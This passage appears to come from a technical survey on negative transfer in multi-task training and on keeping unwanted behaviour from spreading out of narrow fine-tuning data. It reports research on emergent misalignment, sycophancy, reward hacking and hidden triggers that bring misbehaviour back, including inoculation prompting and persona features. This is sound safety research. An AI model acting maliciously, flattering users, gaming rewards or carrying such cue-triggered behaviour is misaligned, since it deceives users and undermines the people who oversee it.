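These results fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they come from only two target tasks and a model that loses accuracy for any reason is likely to become less confident too. A changed mixture of images also cannot explain harm between tasks that use the same images. Segmentation, for example, made Standley and colleagues' networks worse at estimating surface normals, so negative transfer probably has several causes.

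### Projecting gradients and adjusting weights

If conflict were the main problem, removing it should help. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this before each update. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Calculate each task's gradient separately.
2. Where gᵢ conflicts with another task's gradient gⱼ, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ, which removes the part of gᵢ that opposes gⱼ.
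3. Add up the adjusted gradients and take a step in the opposite direction.

Suppose the ripeness gradient is (1, 0) and the firmness gradient is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the ripeness gradient, so an ordinary step would leave the ripeness loss about the same. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1.5), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

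Other methods adjust the tasks' weights during training. *αVIL* (Kourdis, Gordon-Hall and Gorinski, 2024) trains briefly on each task from the same starting parameters θ, records the resulting changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and undoes them. It then searches for the multipliers α₁, α₂ and so on that give the model θ + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + … the lowest held-out loss on the target task. Training continues from that model, with α − 1 added to each task's weight. If the firmness task had a weight of 1 and a multiplier of 0.6, its next weight would be 0.6.

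They tested αVIL on images of two overlapping handwritten digits, with one task for each digit. On the top-left digit, test accuracy averaged 96.4 percent for networks trained on that task alone, 95.9 percent with ordinary joint training and 96.6 percent with αVIL. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.3 points, so αVIL's advantage over training on one task is slight. αVIL avoided the harm from joint training largely by dropping the auxiliary task, as it soon reduced the other digit's weight to almost nothing.

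### Branching and merging

ForkMerge compares models with and without the auxiliary task at regular intervals:

1. Copy the current model into two branches.
2. Train one branch on the target task and the other on both tasks, for the same number of steps.
3. Average their parameters as (1 − λ)θ_target + λθ_joint, using the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the best held-out performance on the target task.
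4. Copy the merged model into both branches and repeat.

After one step of plain gradient descent, the average exactly matches the model that joint training with weight λ would produce. After thousands of steps it only approximates that model, but a longer trial gives a less noisy estimate of whether the auxiliary task helps. If the task only does harm, setting λ to 0 discards the joint branch. The table gives accuracy on DomainNet. Auto-λ is another method that adjusts weights during training.

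| Method | Clip art | Paintings | Quick drawings | Average of all six styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task alone | 77.6 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Equal weights | 78.0 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| PCGrad | 78.3 | 68.2 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
| Auto-λ | 78.3 | 70.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Train on all, then fine-tune on the target | 78.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| ForkMerge | 79.9 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

PCGrad barely improved on equal weights, as one would expect if conflict is not the main problem. It also optimises for every task, whereas ForkMerge can prioritise the target. On quick drawings, ForkMerge only matched training on the target alone. Training on all the styles and then fine-tuning on the target did nearly as well as ForkMerge and is much simpler.

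### The case for fixed weights

Kurin and colleagues doubt that such specialised optimizers are needed. They added up the task losses with equal weights and used standard precautions against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. On three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, no specialised method they tested, including PCGrad, consistently did better than this. PCGrad was about 35 times slower on a dataset with 40 facial attributes. With 50 robot tasks, a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the simple sum.

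Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying French's share of the training data from 10 to 90 percent. The results formed a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages, and PCGrad and four other methods only produced points on it. When the team paired French with Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 beat every specialised method on both languages.

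Xin and colleagues partly attribute the improvements reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Searching only three learning rates, as researchers often do, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Rerunning a comparison with several seeds would not reveal this problem.

In theory, however, fixed loss weights can fail to select a balanced solution. Suppose a small model can reach only three pairs of losses on two tasks: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted totals are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so no fixed weights will select the balanced solution. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that this can happen in two-layer linear networks whose shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks. If the layer has at least as many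 units as tasks, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once, and any positive weights will select that solution.

The reply matters less to a developer who cares about one target task, because they don't need a balanced solution. ForkMerge is also newer than both critiques, and Jiang and colleagues did compare it with tuned fixed weights. With only 4,000 labels from the image dataset CIFAR-10, the error rate was 15.7 percent with equal weights, 13.8 percent with the best fixed weights and 13.1 percent with ForkMerge. Tuning the fixed weights achieved about three quarters of ForkMerge's improvement over equal weights, so it is a sensible first step.

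### Interference in language models

Training a language model on one domain can also make it worse at another. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from each of several domains. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Training | Math | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
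| Logic, then math, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then math, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The same three datasets helped or harmed logic performance depending on how the team combined them. Training on math after science also lowered science accuracy by 12.9 points, whereas training on science after math raised math accuracy by 0.5 points.

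*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started from the same base model and found much less interference in reinforcement learning across math, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Mixed training scored 73.4 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.4 percent for training on math alone. On one of two coding tests, it scored 56.6 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for training on code alone. One possible but untested reason for the lower interference is that this model had already been fine-tuned on 14 million examples, so it had less left to learn from reinforcement learning. Results also vary between domains. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on puzzles often improved math scores but often lowered coding scores.

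Gradients are no better a guide to harm in language models than in image models. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, math, general questions and creative writing, in that order. Its math score reached 66.5 after the math stage and fell to 57.7 by the end. Yet the cosine similarity between the gradients for math and general questions stayed close to zero when they trained on all four domains together. This evidence is indirect, because the large drop occurred in the sequential run, while joint training left math at 64.8, about two points below a model trained only on math.

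Their explanation starts from how a later change in the parameters, δ, affects the math loss:

change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the math loss at the end of the math stage, and H describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If training on math has nearly converged, g is close to zero, and so is the first term. The second term can still be large if the loss curves sharply in the direction of δ. A cosine contains no information about curvature, so a value near zero does not rule out harm, and a negative value does not establish it.

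Training on different domains mostly changed different neurons, but math and general questions relied on many of the same ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 24 pairs of fine-tuning tasks, fine-tuning on one task hurt the other more when the two shared a larger number of important components. Freezing the shared components prevented part of this harm.

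The damage can be easy to repair. A short return to math training brought Ding and colleagues' model back to 66.0 and changed its other scores only slightly. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between their scores mean little. Planning can also prevent some of the damage. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) grouped and ordered fine-tuning tasks automatically, which reduced interference overall but not for every task.

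### Accuracy and the learned rule can move apart

All of these studies measured performance on ordinary tests, which a developer who wants to steer a model cannot rely on. The developer therefore needs a second gain, measured on a separating test:

TG_sep(λ, A) = separating-test score with the auxiliary task − score without it

The two gains can have opposite signs. Suppose some warehouse photographs are badly lit, and the grocer adds a task of naming exact shades of red. The network gets better at detecting colour in poor light, so it sorts more warehouse tomatoes correctly. It may also rely more on colour and so reject ripe green tomatoes more often. In that case TG is positive and TG_sep is negative, and a grocer who looked only at TG would keep the task.

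The opposite can happen with firmness. In the invented table, the ordinary gain from firmness was highest, at +1.5 points, when λ was 0.3. Suppose accuracy on the separating test rose by 5 points at that weight and by 40 points at λ = 1. The grocer might gladly accept losing 1 point in the warehouse at the larger weight. Even an auxiliary task with strong negative transfer could be worth using if it favoured the intended rule enough.

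Tests that distinguish between possible generalizations confirm that ordinary accuracy can miss a large change. For example, auxiliary tasks made BERT better at comparing questions that share the same words, but ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the improvement. Lin and colleagues trained smile classifiers with extra annotations instead of an auxiliary task, and these classifiers lost accuracy on the training data while gaining it in the worst test condition.

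Remedies for negative transfer could therefore undo the steering. ForkMerge and αVIL choose task weights by ordinary held-out performance, so they would tend to move the firmness weight away from λ = 1. PCGrad could remove the part of the firmness gradient that shifts the network from using colour to using texture, if following it would temporarily raise the ripeness loss.

The grocer could easily adapt ForkMerge by choosing, at each merge, the λ with the best score on ripe green tomatoes among those that keep warehouse accuracy above an acceptable minimum. The grocer would then need fresh photographs to check the final model, as with an affinity score based on a separating test.

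## Stopping unwanted behaviour from spreading out of a narrow dataset

Target data sometimes contain behaviour that developers would not want a model to show anywhere else, but training on the data can cause it to spread. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the responses did not mention them. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data.

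*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, reports that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. The share rose to 65 percent when the questions evoked a coding context. Training on secure code had no such effect, and apparently neither did training on the same insecure code when users requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

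The insecure-code data fit at least two rules: a narrow one, to put flaws into code, and a broad one, to be malicious in general. Both rules give the same answers to coding requests, but questions on other subjects can show which one the model learned. In most of the experiments below, the narrow rule is the intended one and the broad rule is the proxy. Learning the broad rule is not negative transfer, because the model still learns the target task well.

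*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke et al., 2025) gives several reasons why a developer might train on risky data. For example, training on safety research could be useful, but documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) can teach a model to reward hack. Data can also contain flaws that nobody notices. And some behaviour is useful in one role but dangerous outside it, such as modest power-seeking in a model that manages workers.

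### The persona account

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

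Wang and colleagues explain this with personas, the characters a model learns to represent from its pretraining text. A malicious character would write insecure code and give harmful advice, so making the model more like that character lowers the loss on every bad example at once. It also changes how the model answers everything else.

To look for such personas, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten features strongly affected misalignment, most of all one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In some models, this feature's activity rose before the test questions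 revealed any misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers. The models became broadly misaligned, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written response, they take this result as a sign that training draws on a character the model can already represent. In the toy model with texture and colour, this is like starting with a large g for the malicious persona, so that a small weight on it is enough to fit the data.

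In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues got about as much of it from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. With reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may offer some protection. A third explanation is that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in parameters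 than becoming misaligned on one subject only. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier work that found this difference, which the persona account could explain. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as contested.

### Adding a few hundred good examples

If the broad rule is a proxy, examples of good behaviour on other subjects should count against it. Azarbal and colleagues tested whether a small number of these examples would be enough. The examples made up less than a quarter of the training data and did not cover every situation where bad behaviour might appear.

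In one setting, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well elsewhere. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest responses. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so they counted any lower score as misaligned.

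They compared seven methods, counting plain and up-weighted mixing as one. These two and a method called the KL penalty differ only in their loss. Write CE for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the words of a response, T for the task data and A for the alignment data:

- Plain mixing: L = CE(T and A pooled)
- Up-weighted mixing: L = CE(T) + λ CE(A)
- KL penalty: L = CE(T) + β × average over x in A of KL(p_new(y | x) ‖ p_old(y | x))

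Up-weighted mixing minimizes the usual joint loss, with the alignment data as the auxiliary task. Plain mixing in effect sets λ to the number of alignment examples divided by the number of task examples.

The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here p_old is the original model, p_new is the model in training, and

KL(p_new ‖ p_old) = Σ p_new(y | x) log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

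where the sum runs over possible responses y. The order matters. Suppose that, for some prompt, the original model gives a harmful response 1 percent of the time and the new one gives it half the time. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. Swapping the two models would give only 0.64. In the direction that Azarbal and colleagues chose, the penalty is especially severe when the new model often gives responses that the original would almost never have given.

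The other five methods were:

- The representation constraint penalises changes in the network's internal activity on the alignment data.
- Gradient projection removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient. PCGrad makes the same correction, but only when two gradients conflict.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses.
- Safe LoRA keeps the changes made by a LoRA adapter within a "safety-aligned" set of directions.
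- O-LoRA trains an adapter for each of the two datasets and keeps their changes at right angles.

Plain mixing made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. The model fitted the added examples but did not generalize from them to other situations. Giving those examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general alignment and medical learning, though improving one still reduced the other. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the team left it out of their plots.

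The same 300 examples worked much better as a KL penalty than when mixed into the training data. Qwen3-8B had not written the responses, so a model trained to reproduce them could lower its loss by learning their style. The KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its own earlier behaviour. The examples also came from a dataset of comparisons, and the team later said that some of the "better" responses were only better than the alternative, not good in themselves. Mixing did improve alignment when the team used a more varied safety dataset.

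### A user who is always right

The other setting is a clearer case of ambiguous data. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some chats, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. A model trained on these chats could learn to confirm only correct answers, or it could learn to sycophantically confirm whatever the user says.

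Training improved the model's arithmetic, including its ability to find remainders, which the data never explicitly mentioned. It also made the model more sycophantic. The model more often agreed with false claims, even when it gave the right answer to a direct question. This happened most on mathematical topics, but also on capital cities and medical advice.

The alignment data consisted of chats in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. These chats are counterexamples to the proxy, but on a different subject. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and low sycophancy, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. The ranking is uncertain because the error bars were wide, even with six seeds per method.

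The added data mainly prevented sycophancy on topics close to those it covered. For questions about greatest common divisors, only corrections of false claims about greatest common divisors worked. Similarly, Tu and colleagues found that counterexamples in the target data helped BERT much more than counterexamples in an auxiliary task.

### The trigger-word experiment

To study this more closely, Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to name a colour from the position of a point and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. One colour rule applied to random strings and another to the other six categories. The model learned both rules perfectly, including for new points and words.

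They then changed the rule for positive emotions only, training on nine new words with 20 points each. The model learned the new rule but applied it to every category, and its accuracy on all the others fell to zero.

Adding one word from another category, such as "pizza", usually restored the right colours for that word but not for other foods. Adding five words from one category improved accuracy on the rest of that category and often on other categories. A single example word restored much of the accuracy on random strings, which have the least in common with positive emotions. Accuracy was hardest to restore on negative emotions, and adding examples of them rarely helped other categories.

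The amount of good data needed seems to depend on how hard it is to tell the protected topics from the one being changed. A developer who wants a model to give bad medical advice but good nutrition advice might need many nutrition examples. The team does not claim that this toy problem captures everything about emergent misalignment.

### Choosing better examples

Kaczér and colleagues got much better results from a similar amount of data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad responses in one area and mixed in 5 percent more, or about 270 harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. They also tried choosing those examples by a score:

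score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

The small number ε keeps examples with an unusually low loss from dominating. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an example and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The score is close to the bracketed term in the comparison of joint losses, L_auxiliary(intended) − L_auxiliary(proxy), with the sign reversed. The method uses real models to stand in for the two rules and picks the examples that most favour the intended one. The misaligned models came from areas other than the one under test, so the method does not require knowing the bad data in advance.

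The team removed refusals, which often had the highest scores, because they made the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The KL penalty here applies to the bad data, whereas Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to the alignment data.

| Training | General questions, after bad medical advice | Medical questions | General questions, after bad legal advice | Legal questions |
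|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data only | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty on the bad data | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| With random good examples | 4.4 | 52.0 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| With selected good examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 |

Across four areas, the selected examples reduced broad misalignment by 94 percent on average, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. But each figure comes from one run.

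The added data covered more subjects, which probably helped random examples work here when plain mixing had failed for Azarbal and colleagues. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30, so many answers that would have failed Azarbal and colleagues' threshold of 80 would have passed theirs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured misalignment can shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

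### Does the KL penalty only block learning?

Penalizing a model for changing could stop it from learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the swapped problems, while training with their KL penalty reached only 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of.

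Applying the penalty to alignment data leaves the model freer to learn the task, but the penalty may still block useful generalization. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that the KL penalty looks good in tests like the medical one because the developer there wants a narrow behaviour, so anything that limits generalization will seem to work. They built nine settings in which a desired and an undesired trait both generalize, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. The penalty, applied to neutral chats, did worst overall of the four existing methods they compared, even when they used the best of three strengths for each setting.

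This objection applies less to the experiment on greatest common divisors, where Azarbal and colleagues did want mathematical ability to generalize and the penalty still looked promising. But that result had wide error bars, and Riché and colleagues tested more settings. The KL penalty is a reasonable choice if a developer wants a model to change on one subject only, but it is less suitable for teaching something that should generalize widely.

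### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

Good examples can also hide bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even with 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the usual test questions. But when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. With the same prompt and only 20 percent insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22 percent.

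In a similar experiment, the bad data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the good data were safe recipes without fish. After training on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its responses were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The added chats ruled out being malicious everywhere, but not being malicious whenever a prompt resembled the bad data. That resemblance is a new proxy, like the camera that the grocer's network recognised instead of a ripe tomato. The researchers call the result conditional misalignment. It is broader than the original lesson because, with the right cue, the model misbehaves on subjects unrelated to code or fish.

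Training on good data afterwards has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues eliminated misalignment on their test questions with 200 good examples. After 10,000 such examples, the GPT-4o model of Dubiński and colleagues looked aligned on ordinary questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding prompt, compared with zero for the original model. Quick recoveries can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

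A separating test therefore needs questions on other subjects that also imitate the format and setting of the bad data. Developers can write such questions only if they know which data were bad.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also change the context of the flawed data without adding a task. This is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*:

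1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. Put it in front of the flawed training examples as a system prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad responses less surprising, which reduces the pressure from training to change the model in general. As a simplified case, suppose the model chooses between two responses, and p is the probability it gives to the one in the training data. The loss is −log p, so training increases the model's preference for that response in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.60, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.40.

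In a simple test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on Spanish answers to maths problems, all written in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without an instruction answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the instruction accompanied only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

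The "malicious, evil" instruction also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes in art and music (such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos). The models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only coding did not. This may explain why training on insecure code written for a class had seemed harmless, since the users' requests already gave a reason for the flaws. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on this data did give misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

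The method's effectiveness varies. In Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment only from 19.8 to 9.8 percent after training on bad medical advice, and from 25.3 to 16.5 percent after training on bad legal advice. At Anthropic, it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in realistic reinforcement learning, and the company has begun using it to train its Claude models, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

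Some of Tan and colleagues' results remain unexplained:

- Instructions that mentioned malice almost eliminated misalignment from insecure code, while instructions that mentioned only being evil worked less well.
- They taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than one about capitals.
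- Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well, which did not happen with a Qwen model.
- A harmless-looking system prompt could bring the misalignment back. The paper gives it as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The second version would be much stranger.

### Triggers left by inoculation

Later work confirmed that inoculated behaviour can return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When it was absent from the prompt, seven models called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time. When it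 was present, the rate was close to 100 percent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect.

It may have helped that Anthropic's models learned from their own responses and that those responses included reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, repeating the exact training instruction later produced misaligned responses 11.6 percent of the time if the false answers were GPT-4.1's own and 21.6 percent if they came from another model. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on responses with reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. But the 18.4 percent figure came from a slightly different setup, and the rate was 6.3 percent when the text of the reasoning was removed.

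In 2026, Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction used in inoculation prompting with an adapter. They trained this adapter to show only the unwanted trait, kept it attached and frozen while a second adapter learned the task, and then removed it. In three settings where inoculation prompting left triggers, their basic version left no new triggers that they could find. It also worked for traits that an instruction cannot bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. However, it preserved less of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and the uncertainty across all nine settings was large.

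Stratified inoculation prompting leaves some clean examples without the instruction, so the model also trains on good behaviour in its absence. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) shows that these examples need careful checking. Including flawed responses among them increased the unwanted behaviour at every error rate tested, whereas mistakenly adding the instruction to clean responses made little difference.

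*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces ordinary words with an invented token that other prompts are unlikely to resemble. The table shows its results for a Qwen model on one task. Leakage runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Training | Prompts triggered the unwanted trait | Leakage | Desired trait retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 43.9% | 0.285 | 19.3% |
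| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Invented token | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |

An invented token is not always safe, though. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model such a token during midtraining. A later prompt that mentioned quarantine, a word related to the token, raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on tests similar to the training data. Telling the model that the token did not apply often failed to prevent misbehaviour.

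Prompts that trigger the suppressed behaviour may at least become easier to find. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that produced by the training instruction. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording.

### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

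Inoculation relies on the model attending to an instruction throughout training, but it may stop doing so. If every instruction allows reward hacking, the model can learn to hack without reading the instruction. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex propose preparing the model before reinforcement learning starts. Developers would teach it to want a high score on its current task, perhaps by training on synthetic documents. This wish is the "spillway" motivation, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. If the model then exploited a flaw in the scoring, training would ideally strengthen this limited wish rather than a broader drive for power.

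After deployment, developers would tell the model that it would get the maximum score whatever it did. A model that believed this would have no reason to cheat, and any better motives it had kept could guide its behaviour. The plan fails if training leaves no such motives, or if cheating has become a habit that does not depend on wanting a score. The plan might also make cheating more common during training, and the model might work less hard once a high score was guaranteed. Anders and Alex had begun experiments but had no results to report yet.

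## Documents that explain the intended behaviour

Auxiliary data for a language model need not be examples of good behaviour. They can also be text that describes the intended behaviour and gives reasons for it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, propose doing this in four steps:

1. Write a specification, which sets out how the model should behave and why.
2. Generate a large and varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the specification.
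3. Train the model on these documents during midtraining.
4. Fine-tune the model on chats that demonstrate the specified behaviour.

Chat data is often ambiguous because it shows what a well-behaved assistant did but not why. A model can therefore learn to behave well in similar chats without learning the principle behind the behaviour. The documents are meant to teach that principle, and the chats are then meant to teach the model to act on it.

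### Two explanations for a taste in cheese

Li and colleagues tested the idea with chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from favouring American products, or from taste in cheese alone, so the chats fit at least three rules.

The team wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by support for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

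The pro-American dataset published for *Model Spec Midtraining* contains 6,400 documents about an AI assistant called Llama. They include a review of an organic Monterey Jack, a podcast transcript, software test logs and a newsletter from an association of cheese importers. About 1,600 discuss what makes a cheese American, and 1,400 discuss the nationalist philosophy behind Llama's tastes. The rest cover the cheeses it likes or dislikes and how it talks about them.

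Li and colleagues checked which value each model had learned by asking about other subjects. They tested for affordability with choices between items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and for pro-American values with political questions about economics and culture. Each model favoured the value from its own documents. The chats were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

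But thousands of documents praising loyalty to America might make a model pro-American regardless of later training, so the team trained control models on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese chats. Averaged over four seeds, these models showed the values less strongly than models that also trained on the chats. The chats therefore seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents had used to explain them.

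### Repeating the experiment on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reran the cheese experiment on six models and got less consistent results. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents can make a model more pro-American by themselves, and they can change what it learns from the chats. Only the second effect concerns how a model generalizes from ambiguous data. To isolate it, the team calculated an interaction for each value:

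interaction = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(chats only) + T(neither)

T measures how strongly the model shows the value, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither the documents nor the chats, 0.45 with only the chats, 0.60 with only the documents and 0.80 with both. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.45 + 0.40 = +0.15. If the model scored 0.65 with both, the interaction would be zero, because the combined effect would equal the sum of the separate effects. The table gives the measured interactions, with an asterisk where the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

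| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the twelve interactions are positive with an interval above zero, though one of these intervals is only just above it. Llama had the largest interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability. It did no better with the affordability documents and the chats than with the chats alone.

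An interaction can be positive even when the cheese chats make a model less pro-American. The chats lowered OLMo's score when it had been trained on the pro-American documents, but they lowered it more when it had not.

Baines and colleagues trained each model with only one seed and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their results do not refute the original ones. But they suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and the value.

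### A charter for trading ships

Models associate cheese, prices and America with many things from pretraining. To avoid these associations, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter or simply choose the cheapest crew. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and has further rules for ties. It never mentions price, so the team could make the two approaches agree or disagree by changing only what the crews charged.

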